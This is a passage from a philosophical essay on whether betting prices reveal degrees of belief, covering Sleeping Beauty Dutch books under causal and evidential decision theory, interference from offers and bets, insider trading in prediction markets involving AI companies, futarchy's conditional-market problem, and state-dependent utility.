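Whether she should care depends on a long-running dispute about rational choice. In causal decision theory, a person weighs only what her act will cause, while in evidential decision theory she also weighs what it is evidence for. Beauty will be in the same state of mind at every waking, so her accepting a bet now is very good evidence that she accepts it on the other day as well, though it doesn't cause her to. Frank Arntzenius pointed out in 2002 that this matters to Beauty's bets.

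Take a Beauty whose credence in Heads is 1/2, and offer her £10 at even odds on Heads. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she reasons that accepting goes with winning £10 once or losing £10 twice. The value of accepting is

1/2 × £10 − 1/2 × £20 = −£5,

and the value of refusing is zero, so she refuses.

If she is a causal decision theorist, she treats her choice on the other day as something she cannot now affect. These are her total results from the waking bets:

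| | Heads | Tails, and she bets on the other day | Tails, and she does not bet on the other day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept now | +£10 | −£20 | −£10 |
| Refuse now | £0 | −£10 | £0 |

If she accepts, she is £10 better off after Heads and £10 worse off after Tails than if she refuses, whatever she does on the other day. At a credence of 1/2, even odds are therefore fair to her, and she will accept if the bookmaker adds a penny to the prize. The causal Beauty takes even odds on Heads when her credence in Heads is at least 1/2, while the evidential Beauty takes them only when it is at least 2/3, because she counts the loss after Tails twice.

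The same reasoning gives the fair price q for any credence P. For the causal Beauty, P(1−q) = (1−P)q, so q = P. For the evidential Beauty, P(1−q) = 2(1−P)q, which is the payoff-weight formula with a weight of 2 on Tails.

| Credence in Heads on waking | Fair price for a causal decision theorist | Fair price for an evidential decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

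So whatever the credence is, the price matches it for causal decision theorists but not for evidential ones. Bradley and Leitgeb want to combine a credence of 1/2 with a price of 1/3, and Bovens and Rabinowicz reply that this requires assuming evidential decision theory.

This diagnosis looks right, although Bradley and Leitgeb never mention the theory. They get a negative value for Beauty's bet by adding the Monday bet, which they count as worth zero, to the Tuesday bet, which is worth less than zero. But a halfer who has just woken gives "Monday and Heads" a probability of 1/2 and "Monday and Tails" 1/4. With £10 at stake, the Monday possibilities contribute £5 − £2.50 = £2.50 to the bet's value, and the Tuesday possibility contributes −£2.50. The total is zero, so she has no reason to refuse. The Monday part comes to zero if she is a thirder, or if she is adding up the results of always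 accepting, as she might have done on Sunday. A causal decision theorist can't evaluate always accepting on Monday, because when she wakes she can choose only what to do now.

### Who should worry about the sure loss?

Only a price of 1/3 avoids a Dutch book, and two of the four combinations in the table produce it. The philosopher R. A. Briggs argued in 2010 that causal decision theorists should therefore be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Hitchcock's bets guarantee a loss for a causal halfer. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe another set of bets that guarantee a loss for an evidential thirder, who prices Heads at 1/5. On Sunday she pays £30 for a ticket that returns £60 if the coin lands Heads. At each waking she sells, for £10, a ticket that pays £50 on Heads. If the coin lands Heads, she gains £30 on Sunday's ticket and loses £40 on Monday's. If it lands Tails,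 she loses £30 on Sunday's ticket and keeps £20 from the two she sold, so she loses £10 either way.

Bovens and Rabinowicz allow that one might call the choice between a causal thirder and an evidential halfer "a stalemate", though they side with the causal thirder. It would be odd if Beauty had to settle a dispute about rational choice before deciding how likely it is that the coin landed Heads. Briggs admits that the argument mixes practical and theoretical rationality, but replies that Dutch book arguments have always done so. That is true, and it may be a reason to trust them less here. The strength of Elga's argument for 1/3 doesn't depend on whether anyone offers Beauty a bet.

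Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, defends the causal halfer, who seems to fare worst. In his example, Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in Heads and can pay $40 at each waking for a ticket that returns $100 on Heads. He denies that her betting odds differ from her credence. She should buy, since she will either gain $60 or lose $40. But if she also paid $65 on Sunday for a ticket that returns $140 on Tails, she is certain to lose $5 overall. Schwarz accepts both that she should buy and that she will lose, and says she is rational anyway.

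He compares Beauty's situation to a game for two people. You and a clone of yourself each have a box. Both boxes contain $60 if a coin landed heads, and both are empty if it landed tails. You keep whatever is in your own box if you open it, and you pay $40 for each empty box that either of you opens. Opening your box is worth $10 more to you on average than leaving it shut, whatever the clone does. Since the clone thinks as you do, you both open, and you lose $10 on average, when you would have broken even if both boxes had stayed shut. The payoffs are the same as Beauty's, with her other waking in place of the clone. Causal decision theorists already accept that good reasoning can leave people worse off in such games, because nobody can control what the clone does. They say the same about Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a fortune in a box only for those he expects to pass up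 a smaller sum.

A commenter on Schwarz's post who signed himself Darren, and may well have been Bradley, pointed out a shorter calculation. A causal decision theorist can ignore the other day and multiply $60 and −$40 by her credences, so with a credence of 1/2 she should accept the bet. Schwarz agreed, but preferred the longer version because it shows the similarity to the clones. If the commenter was Bradley, he had granted that a causal halfer should accept a waking bet at worse than 2 to 1, although he and Leitgeb had said in their paper that she should refuse it.

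A drawback of Schwarz's view is that, in Hitchcock's version, a causal halfer who expects to accept the waking bets would pay nearly £5 on Sunday to have them cancelled, and then gladly take them on Monday. Still, the view exposes a weakness in Hitchcock's argument, which Yamada criticises from the other direction. Hitchcock needs causal decision theory to get the halfer to accept the waking bets, but he then faults her for a loss that builds up over three separate decisions, none of which causes the others. A causal decision theorist thinks that such a total is no reason to change any one of the decisions. So a thirder who relies on causal decision theory to justify a price of 1/3 can't also use the Dutch book to support it. If she counts the whole week's losses instead, Yamada says, she should demand 4 to 1, the evidential price of 1/5. Yamada himself prefers the double halfer's position.

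The evidential halfer may not be safe from a sure loss either. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a variant in which evidential decision theorists are certain to lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. He has to assume that Beauty's choice is evidence about what she would do in situations where her information is different but "symmetric".

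An example from Michael Titelbaum helps show why that assumption matters. A friend leaves a red sheet of paper by Beauty's bed on one day and a blue sheet on the other, and a die roll decides the order. If she sees red, she can rule out the case in which the coin landed Heads and the Monday sheet was blue. Many double halfers would update on this and lower their credence in Heads to 1/3, although the colour seems to have nothing to do with the coin. If a Beauty who updates this way also thinks that her choice on seeing red is a sign of what she does on seeing blue, she counts the Tails loss twice. Her price then falls to 1/5, and the bookmaker can exploit her as he would an evidential thirder.

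### A Dutch book with only one waking bet

A simpler way to avoid these problems is to stop repeating the bet. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, reject Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism of Hitchcock but have their own serious worries about his argument, so they build a new Dutch book for 1/3. In Yamada's account, the bookmaker makes one offer on Sunday, another after Beauty has woken and learned that it is Monday, and none on Tuesday.

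Lewis's halfer is 2/3 confident of Heads by then, so she will risk £20 to win £10 on it. If she has already put £15 on Tails at even odds on Sunday, her results are:

| | Sunday | Monday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −£15 | +£10 | −£5 |
| Tails | +£15 | −£20 | −£5 |

Bradley and Leitgeb's reply to Hitchcock doesn't apply here, because there is no Tuesday bet that exists only if it loses. Causal and evidential decision theorists also agree about a bet that happens once. For both reasons, this is a much better argument against Lewis than Hitchcock's. It doesn't work against the double halfer, whose credence on Monday is 1/2 and who therefore wants even odds. We can get from that credence to 1/3 on waking only if we assume that Beauty should update in the ordinary way when she learns the day, which the double halfer denies. In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano tries to defend this assumption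 by arguing that the standard theory of updating can handle Beauty's situation and that the thirder satisfies it.

### Betting a share of one's wealth

These arguments all assume that Beauty cares about her average winnings. Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, objects that nobody should accept a series of bets without considering how large they are relative to her wealth. He lets Beauty choose what fraction of her wealth to stake at even odds, on Sunday and at each waking. To maximize her average final wealth, she would stake everything on Tails every time. She would then have eight times her money after Tails and nothing after Heads, an average of four times, but if she kept repeating the experiment she would eventually go bankrupt.

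Abramowitz has Beauty maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth instead. To do so, she stakes nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on Tails at each waking. Over one Heads experiment and one Tails experiment, her wealth grows by a factor of 2/3 × 4/3 × 4/3 = 32/27, or about 19 percent. Abramowitz infers her credence from the size of the bet. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets to maximise growth, someone with credence p in Tails stakes a fraction p − (1−p) of her wealth at even odds. A stake of 1/3 means p is 2/3, so he concludes that Beauty is a thirder. He also proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that make her wealth grow is immune to Dutch books, and that a halfer with the same policy is not.

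Like Hitchcock, Abramowitz infers a belief from a bet. To find the best stake, he gives each side of the coin a probability of 1/2 and counts the waking bet twice after Tails. A halfer choosing one stake for all her wakings would do the same calculation and also get 1/3. He then turns the stake back into a credence with the Kelly formula, which is for a single bet on each toss.

The two decision theories divide growth-seekers just as they divide people who care about average winnings. A causal halfer would stake nothing at a waking, because she thinks she has one even-odds bet on a fair coin. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer would both stake 1/3, and an evidential thirder would stake 3/5. So the dispute arises even among people who don't value every pound alike, and an observer can misjudge a person's credence from the size of her bet as well as from its price.

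### Two kinds of credence?

Rees thinks that halfers and thirders are talking about different quantities. Beauty wakes on Monday if the coin lands Heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands Tails, so each of the three possible wakings has a 1/2 chance of happening. These chances add up to 1.5, the average number of times she wakes, and dividing the chance of the Heads waking by this total gives 1/3. Rees calls this her "de se credence" (roughly, her credence about her own place in the world) and says that it should guide her bets, while her ordinary credence in Heads stays at 1/2.

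Rees contrasts Beauty with a version of Elga's Dr. Evil, a villain on the Moon who learns that there is a 1/2 chance that a brain in a vat on Earth is having exactly his experiences. There are again three possibilities: there is no brain, there is one and he is the villain, or there is one and he is the brain. But he can't be both in turn, so he can't suffer the same loss twice. Rees gives him a credence of 1/4 that he is the brain and says his betting odds should match.

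The comparison shows why repetition matters to Beauty, who pays for both of her bets if the coin lands Tails. It is less successful at settling the dispute. Thirders say that 1/3 is how confident Beauty should be that the coin landed Heads, and renaming that number doesn't show that they are mistaken.

### The same bets in Hallucination

Bradley and Leitgeb's broader claim doesn't depend on who is right about Beauty. The hallucinating bettor seems to get two offers after Heads and two after Tails, so even someone who counts experiences, as thirders do, will agree with halfers that the probability of Heads is 1/2.

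Her price is the same under causal and evidential decision theory. If she is a causal decision theorist, she considers only the present offer, which is twice as likely to be a real bet that loses as a real bet that wins, so her price is 1/3. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she assumes she will accept both offers, winning once after Heads or losing twice after Tails. At price q, she breaks even when 1/2 × (1−q) = 1/2 × 2q, so q is again 1/3. In Forgery, where there is only one offer, both theories give a price of zero.

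Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that there is a gap between price and belief in both of these cases, though they deny that there is one in Sleeping Beauty for a causal decision theorist. Sleeping Beauty was therefore a poor example for Bradley and Leitgeb to base their argument on, since the gap appears there only if Beauty is an evidential decision theorist. A thirder who accepts causal decision theory and thinks that Beauty's price of 1/3 matches her credence still has to admit that the hallucinating bettor, whose price is also 1/3, has a credence of 1/2.

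## What if the offer of a bet, or the bet itself, changes the probability?

In many ordinary bets, the offer is a clue to the outcome, or accepting it affects the outcome. Neither is true of the coin bet in Forgery. Ramsey noticed the problem in 1926 and compared it to measuring an electric field. A physicist can measure the field at a point by putting a charge there and seeing what force acts on it. But the new charge moves the other charges, so the field he measures may differ from the one that was there before. Ramsey wrote that proposing a bet to someone "may inevitably alter" their opinion in the same way.

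Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this the interference problem. In its causal form, betting on an event makes the event more or less likely. In its evidential form, the offer of a bet, or someone's response to it, is evidence about whether the event will happen. Either form can make the betting price differ from the bettor's belief, even if the bettor values every dollar equally and the stake is the same whatever happens.

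### Bets that alter the event

Someone who is 95 percent sure of falling asleep tonight might lie awake if he had £1,000 riding on it. He knows this about himself, so he won't pay anywhere near £950 for a ticket that returns £1,000 if he sleeps. In this example, which Rabinowicz and Eriksson take from Hájek, trying to win is what loses the bet. Worry can do the same damage, as when someone bets that she will be happy next week and then frets about her money. Rees adds a snooker player whose credence in potting a ball is 0.2 but who won't stake £1,000 on it at 4 to 1, because the pressure might make him miss. (Or he might thrive on it, in which case he should accept slightly worse odds.)

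Bets on one's own choices are harder still to interpret. Suppose a woman would rather go to a party than stay at home, and the difference is worth £5 to her. She should buy a £30 ticket that pays £100 if she stays at home, because she can then stay in and make a £70 profit. She shouldn't buy a 30p ticket that pays £1 if she stays at home, because a 70p profit isn't enough to keep her in. Both tickets cost 30 percent of their payout, so no single price can express how likely she thinks she is to stay at home.

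Wolfgang Spohn made this argument in 1977, and some defenders of the betting interpretation concluded that people have no probabilities for choices they are still deliberating about. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the same argument would rule out probabilities for what she will do next year, and people plainly do have beliefs about that. To save the interpretation, its defenders would have to imagine that she forgets each bet before the time comes to act.

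Anyone with influence over public policy is in a similar position when betting on it. Suppose a lobbyist thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a legislature will pause the training of large AI models, and doesn't care whether it does. For $1 million, she could run a campaign that raises the chance to 50 percent, or an opposing one that lowers it to 10 percent. If she holds tickets that pay a total of $1 million if the pause happens, raising the chance would add only $200,000 to their expected value. That is less than the campaign would cost, so she won't run it, and her fair price for the tickets is 30 cents per dollar of payout.

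If the tickets pay $10 million, the $1 million campaign adds $2 million to their expected value, so it is worth running. The tickets are then worth $5 million to her, or $4 million after paying for the campaign, so she would buy at any price below 40 cents on the dollar. If she sold the tickets instead, she would fund the opposing campaign. She would expect to pay out $1 million and spend another $1 million on the campaign, so she would sell at any price above 20 cents. Between 20 and 40 cents, she expects to profit from either side of the bet, so the price does not reveal that her belief is 30 percent. Bets below $5 million avoid this distortion because neither campaign would pay for itself.

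The prediction market Polymarket published a ban in March 2026 on bets by people in a position to influence the outcome (Fortune, 2026). Its rival Kalshi has suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races, according to a headline linked in ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). A candidate who bets against himself can win the bet by dropping out. Markets can easily check a bettor's name against a list of candidates, but donors and lobbyists are much harder to spot.

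### Offers that carry information

Rabinowicz and Eriksson find four points at which a bet can be evidence about its own subject.

| What happens | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Someone offers her a bet | He may know something that she doesn't |
| She accepts a bet that she is not a gambler | Accepting suggests that she is one |
| She offers a bet that she loves risk | Offering suggests that she does |
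| Someone accepts a bet that she offered | He may know something that she doesn't |

The second and third cases depend on the dispute about rational choice that came up in the Sleeping Beauty case. Taking one bet may show that someone is already a gambler, but it doesn't make her one. An evidential decision theorist lowers her price to allow for that evidence, while a causal decision theorist ignores it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson accept that these two cases fail as counterexamples if causal decision theory is right. The other two remain counterexamples on either theory. In the first, she has the evidence before she chooses. In the fourth, her offer counts only if someone takes it up, so she should price it like a called-off bet.

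How far should she move her price for a stranger who may know more than she does? Suppose her credence in A is 0.5 and he proposes a one-dollar bet. There is a 20 percent chance that he knows the answer, in which case he offers to sell her a ticket on A if A is false and to buy one if A is true. Otherwise he knows nothing and is equally likely to offer either. If A is true, the chance that he offers to sell is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If A is false, it is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. After an offer to sell, her credence in A should be

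(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4,

so she should pay at most 40 cents. If he offers to buy, her credence rises to 0.6 and she should demand at least 60. She was exactly half sure before he spoke, and now there is no price at which she would take either side.

More generally, if the chance that he knows is k, an offer to sell divides her odds on A by (1+k)/(1−k), and an offer to buy multiplies them by the same number. These are the resulting prices in cents:

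| Chance that he knows | Credence 0.5: most she pays | Credence 0.5: least she accepts | Credence 0.05: most she pays | Credence 0.05: least she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 5% | 47.5 | 52.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 40 | 60 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 1.7 | 13.6 |

Rees recommends refusing to bet within such a range of odds, and infers that betting odds and credences will then never match for anyone who doesn't think herself omniscient. That seems too pessimistic, because the person's original credence lies inside the range, and the range is narrow when the other party is unlikely to know much.

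Lowering the price does not protect her against a bookmaker who names her side only after she agrees to bet, because a lower price helps her only if she turns out to be the buyer.

### Is a changed opinion a counterexample?

Bradley and Leitgeb don't consider the stranger's offer a counterexample, because her belief and her price are both 0.4 once he has offered to sell. But Rabinowicz and Eriksson are right that anyone who identifies beliefs with betting prices must also account for the belief she had before he made the offer.

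Usually nobody is offering a person a bet, so if we define her credence as a betting price, it has to be the price she *would* accept if somebody did. On that definition, her credence is 0.4 if we imagine a stranger selling the bet and 0.6 if we imagine him buying it, though her actual credence is 0.5.

A defender could say that she does have a disposition to trade at 50 cents, but that testing it destroys it. Philosophers call such dispositions finkish. C. B. Martin's example is a wire that would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, except that a circuit-breaker would cut in at the moment of contact. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find the defender's reply attractive but odd. A disposition might occasionally vanish when tested, but if it does so as a rule, there is little reason to think it exists, and no way to observe beliefs through it.

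This problem is less serious for the milder view that bets only measure belief. Richard Jeffrey, one of its advocates, accepted that betting rates sometimes measure beliefs badly, but a thermometer that works only over a certain range is still useful. Rabinowicz and Eriksson object that no range of propositions is safe, since somebody might know more than the bettor about any of them. They are right, but an experimenter can choose the circumstances of the offer rather than the proposition. An offer from someone who obviously knows nothing about A will hardly change the bettor's opinion of A.

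### A condition for accepting a bet

Both forms of interference fit into one condition. Let B stand for "she buys the ticket on A" and O for "she has the opportunity to buy it". Write B □→ A for "if she were to buy the ticket, A would be true". Then, according to Rabinowicz and Eriksson, a price q is acceptable to her if and only if

q ≤ P(B □→ A | O).

In words, the price must not exceed her credence, supposing she has the chance to bet, that A would hold if she did. If betting has no effect on A, the right-hand side reduces to P(A | O), which is 0.4 for the woman facing the stranger. If the opportunity to bet is also no evidence about A, the right-hand side reduces further to P(A), and she can bet at her credence in A. In their longer paper, *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (2013), Eriksson and Rabinowicz conclude that this more complicated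 belief is the one that guides rational betting.

They offer the condition only as a rough one, and set aside a complication about deliberation. While deciding, a bettor may notice which way she is leaning, and even a causal decision theorist should use that evidence.

A larger gap is that the condition gives the wrong answer in Forgery. Nothing interferes with the coin there, so the right-hand side is 1/2, yet she should pay nothing for Heads. The bookmaker who names her side later slips through in the same way. Interference changes which credence belongs in the calculation, while payoff weights change what she does with it. To cover both, write r for P(B □→ A | O) and put it into the earlier formula:

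q/(1−q) = [r/(1−r)] × [w_A/w_N].

To work back from q to P(A), an observer now has to know the weights, what the bettor inferred from the offer, and how she expects the bet to affect A's probability.

### Inside information at AI companies

Anyone who bets on the release date of an AI model may be betting against the people who set it. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Nobody has shown that the account owners had inside information. They had placed the bets over the previous week, and they could have guessed by luck that a release would come within a week or so.

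A dismissal at OpenAI is firmer evidence. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a WIRED report that the company fired someone who, according to its executive Fidji Simo, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data firm Unusual Whales has flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. The firm looked at signs such as account age and bet size, which justify suspicion but don't prove insider trading.

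The most detailed case involves Google's search data. In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, with using confidential data to bet on Polymarket. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), he allegedly first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the year's most-searched person, then bet on the singer D4vd when internal figures showed D4vd in the lead. The market probability for D4vd was near zero at the time of that bet, according to the complaint quoted in ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). Spagnuolo's lawyers moved to dismiss the charges in September (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket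 Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

Suppose an outsider in such a market thinks that D4vd has a 1 percent chance, so she would expect to profit by selling at 2 cents. A large order to buy at that price should raise her credence, because people with no information seldom place large orders on someone so unlikely to win. Say they do so one time in a hundred, and there is a 20 percent chance that the buyer knows the answer and would buy if, and only if, D4vd had won. The order is then 26 times as likely if D4vd won as if he didn't (0.208 against 0.008), and her credence should rise from 1 percent to about 21 percent. The danger from an informed counterparty is much greater here than in the table above, where ignorant strangers bought as often as they sold.

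It is hard to tell from results alone how common such counterparties are. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* counted bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less. Across Polymarket, 14 percent of them won, but in political markets 25 percent did. Insiders may explain the difference, but the political bets may also have been at higher prices within that range, and a 30-cent bet should win far more often than a 5-cent one. In a study described in Hong's *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (2026), Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir estimated profits of $143 million on bets that won nearly 70 percent of the time, "well in excess of chance".

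The economist Robin Hanson, a pioneer of prediction markets, welcomes insiders. "You want them trading," he told Fortune, because markets exist to inform decisions. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that the platforms have courted people with inside knowledge as a source of "signal". Informed trades push the price towards the right answer, which helps someone who wants to know when a model will come out. But they make the price a worse guide to what ordinary bettors believe, because it includes knowledge those bettors lack, and because sensible bettors will bid less than they would if they trusted the other side.

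### Contracts that depend on a decision

Hanson also sees a use for insiders in helping organisations choose between options. Since 1999 he has argued that organisations should use markets to make such choices, an idea he calls futarchy when it applies to government. For each option, people trade contracts on an outcome they care about, and everyone gets a refund unless the decision-maker picks that option. These are called-off bets, so their prices at best measure conditional credences.

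The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that a decision-maker needs P(A | do(B)), the probability of A if you *make* B true, rather than P(A | B), the probability of A if you *learn* that B is true. For example, Tesla's shares might trade lower in the market that is conditional on the board firing Elon Musk, even if traders think his successor would do slightly better, because they also think that a chair who fired him probably hates him and would harm the company in other ways. Anders_H made the general point in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with a story about a presidential election, and Dynomight compared conditional markets to observational studies in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*.

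A contract on AI policy could mislead people badly in this way. A market might offer two contracts on whether a serious AI accident will happen next year, one that applies if a government pauses AI training and one that applies if it doesn't. The government, unlike the traders, can see whether there are alarming signs.

| | Alarming signs (20% likely) | No alarming signs (80% likely) |
|---|---|---|
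| Chance that the government orders a pause | 90% | 10% |
| Risk of an accident with a pause | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of an accident without one | 40% | 4% |

Most pauses would follow alarming signs. The probability of an accident given a pause is (0.18 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.02)/0.26, or about 14 percent, and without a pause it is about 5 percent. Honest, well-calibrated traders would therefore price the contracts at 14 cents and 5 cents. Pausing halves the risk, from 11.2 percent if the government never paused to 5.6 percent if it always did, but a reader who took the difference in prices for the effect of the policy would conclude that a pause nearly triples the risk.

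Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily fix this, as Dynomight shows with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads. The coin with the higher price is tossed, and bets on the other are refunded. If traders expect to find out about coin B before the close, they should bid more for it than for coin A, because they will get their money back if it turns out to be the tails coin. Even if the market picks the wrong coin one time in ten, the fair price of the B contract is 0.59 × 0.9 divided by (0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.1), or about 93 cents. When Bolton Bailey tried the game with real traders, they bid coin B far above coin A until the reveal.

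Dynomight also proves that no payout rule can make traders always bid their true beliefs if the market refunds them when the final price is too low. Beliefs about what would happen in the refunded cases can't affect anyone's winnings, so two people who disagree only about those cases will bid the same. For the same reason, the betting price didn't reveal the bettor's credence in Forgery when the payoff weight was zero.

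Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the coin prices are badly biased, but says the bias appears when the decision depends on information that comes out after traders set the price. He would let people who know what the decision-maker knows trade in the market, and have the decision-maker announce the timing of the decision just before making it. If the timing is uncertain, he would hold a market before each possible date and include "wait" among the options. In the example of the pause, traders who knew about the alarming signs would price the two contracts at 20 and 40 cents, and the comparison would be correct.

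A commenter on Dynomight's post reaches a similar view from the trader's side. Traders can safely overbid for an option that looks unlikely to win, such as amputating a leg to treat cancer, because they will probably get a refund. Overbidding costs them money once the option might win without further tests. If the commenter is right, the prices of unpopular options are the least trustworthy.

Hanson and Dynomight largely agree about the arithmetic. They disagree about how often anyone can arrange events in the right order, and Dynomight has the stronger case on public policy, because governments rarely announce that they have stopped gathering information. Hanson's first remedy requires officials, or others with the same information, to bet on decisions before the public hears of them, which Kalshi's rules forbid. Making the decision at random would also work, because a coin toss isn't evidence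 of anything else, but it is hard to imagine a government deciding to pause AI research that way. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, and suggests reading their prices like observational statistics. For example, people with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke.

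## What if money is worth more when the event happens?

In Forgery, a bettor who wins on Heads gets worthless notes. Genuine money also changes in value between outcomes, less drastically but far more often. A pound won in a year when prices double buys half as much as it otherwise would, and a pound won just after losing a job matters more than a pound won while earning a salary. Economists call value (or utility) state-dependent when the same sum is worth more to someone in some outcomes, or "states", than in others. The two sides of a bet then have different payoff weights, even if every offer is real and the ticket has the same face value in every outcome.

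### Betting in dollars and in yen

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane of Carnegie Mellon University gave a clean example in *When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief* (1990). Tomorrow a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen, and an imaginary bettor called Smith is betting on which. He can change money at the going rate without a fee. His fair price in dollars for a ticket on each rate is a third of the stake, so he seems to think the three rates are equally likely.

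Now suppose he bets in yen, with a stake of ¥1,500 that will be worth $15, $12 or $10 tomorrow. If he buys a ticket on the first rate at a price of q, he gains 15(1−q) dollars if he is right and loses 12q or 10q dollars if he is wrong. His dollar prices are equal, so a dollar gained at one rate offsets a dollar lost at another. He therefore breaks even when 15(1−q) = 12q + 10q, which gives q = 15/37.

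| Yen per dollar | ¥1,500 in dollars | He breaks even when | Fair price in yen | Fair price in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $15 | 15(1−q) = 22q | 15/37 (0.41) | 1/3 |
| 125 | $12 | 12(1−q) = 25q | 12/37 (0.32) | 1/3 |
| 150 | $10 | 10(1−q) = 27q | 10/37 (0.27) | 1/3 |

Each set of prices adds up to 1, so each is coherent, and a bookmaker can't make a Dutch book in either currency or by mixing the two. If we give each rate a probability of a third, every bet Smith thinks is fair averages zero dollars, whether it pays in dollars or yen. Any collection of these bets also averages zero, so it can't lose at all three rates.

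Smith's credence that a dollar will buy 100 yen depends on how much money is worth to him at each exchange rate. If he lives in Ohio and a dollar is worth the same to him at every rate, his credence is 1/3. If he lives in Osaka and a yen is worth the same to him at every rate, it is 15/37. He could also have a credence of 1/2 in the 100-yen rate and 1/4 in each of the other two, if a dollar is worth half as much to him at 100 yen as at the others.

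### Almost any belief fits the same bets

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that this freedom is general. Suppose that a person's choices fit a probability P and a value u(x) for x dollars that is the same in every state. She ranks each option by multiplying P(s) by the value of what the option pays in state s, and adding up over all the states. Take any other probability Q that assigns zero to exactly the same states as P. Wherever Q(s) is above zero, let the value of x dollars in s be

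v_s(x) = [P(s)/Q(s)] × u(x).

Then Q(s) × v_s(x) = P(s) × u(x) in every such state, and the remaining states add nothing to either total. Every option therefore has the same total under Q and v as under P and u, so a person described by either pair makes exactly the same choices.

Someone whose fair price for rain is 30 cents may be 30 percent sure of rain. She could also be 90 percent sure, if a dollar is worth 21 times as much to her on dry days as on wet ones. The payoff-weight formula has two unknowns, her credence and the ratio of the weights, so the price alone does not determine her credence.

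Seeing more bets would not help an observer choose between the two descriptions, because both rank all possible bets in the same order, whatever their size or complexity. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, finds only one conclusion that is safe in every case: a person whose preferences depend on what she gets if an event happens gives that event a probability above zero.

Some forms of state-dependence show up in a person's bets. Baccelli imagines a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets. Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. His bets will also depend on how her death would affect him.

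| If she dies | What his bets look like |
|---|---|
| He enjoys everything half as much | He prices her survival at 2/3 |
| Nothing matters to him any more | He prices her survival at 1 and her death at 0 |
| He becomes cautious, and x dollars are worth √x | Which event he would rather bet on changes with the size of the prize |
| He renounces the world and wants no money | He would rather hold a ticket that can't win than one that pays if she dies |

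The cautious surgeon prefers a $100 ticket on an event that has a probability of 1/10 and in which his wife lives to a $100 ticket on her death. The first is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10 to him, and the second 1/2 × √100 = 5. If the prize is $9, the tickets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he prefers the one on her death. No single set of beliefs with a fixed value for money explains both choices, so the decision theorist can tell that something is wrong. He can't tell this from the bets of a surgeon who would enjoy everything half as much if she died, because a more optimistic man whose money kept its value would make the same bets. A surgeon to whom nothing would matter if she died bets as if he were certain that she will live.

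### What would settle the matter?

An observer who knew of one prize worth the same to Smith at every exchange rate could work out Smith's credences. Leonard Savage assumed that prizes have fixed values of this kind in his 1954 theory of choice, which is the standard way to derive probabilities from preferences. The economist Robert Aumann wrote to him about a case much like the surgeon's. Savage replied that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

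Savage tried to solve this by describing the prizes more fully, as "$50 and she has died" or "$50 and she is cured". Those prizes may well have fixed values. But his theory also requires the surgeon to have preferences about every way of attaching prizes to outcomes, including an option that delivers "$50 and she is cured" after she has died. Baccelli objects that nearly all the new options are impossible in this way.

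A case in *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) shows how much the inferred belief depends on the assumption that money is worth the same whether or not the event happens. A woman's husband is paralysed but may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he is still paralysed then. Buying it would leave her $10,000 worse off if he recovers and $90,000 better off if he doesn't. If money is worth the same to her either way, she thinks he has a 90 percent chance of recovery. But she might value extra money more if he recovers, since they could enjoy it together. If it would be worth twice as much to her then, she thinks his chance of recovery is 9/11, or about 82 percent. If it would be worth nine times as much, she thinks his chance is 50 percent.

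An insurer who only wants to predict which policies she will buy can use any of these numbers, because they all predict the same purchases. But predicting whether she will book a summer holiday for two requires the number that matches what she believes.

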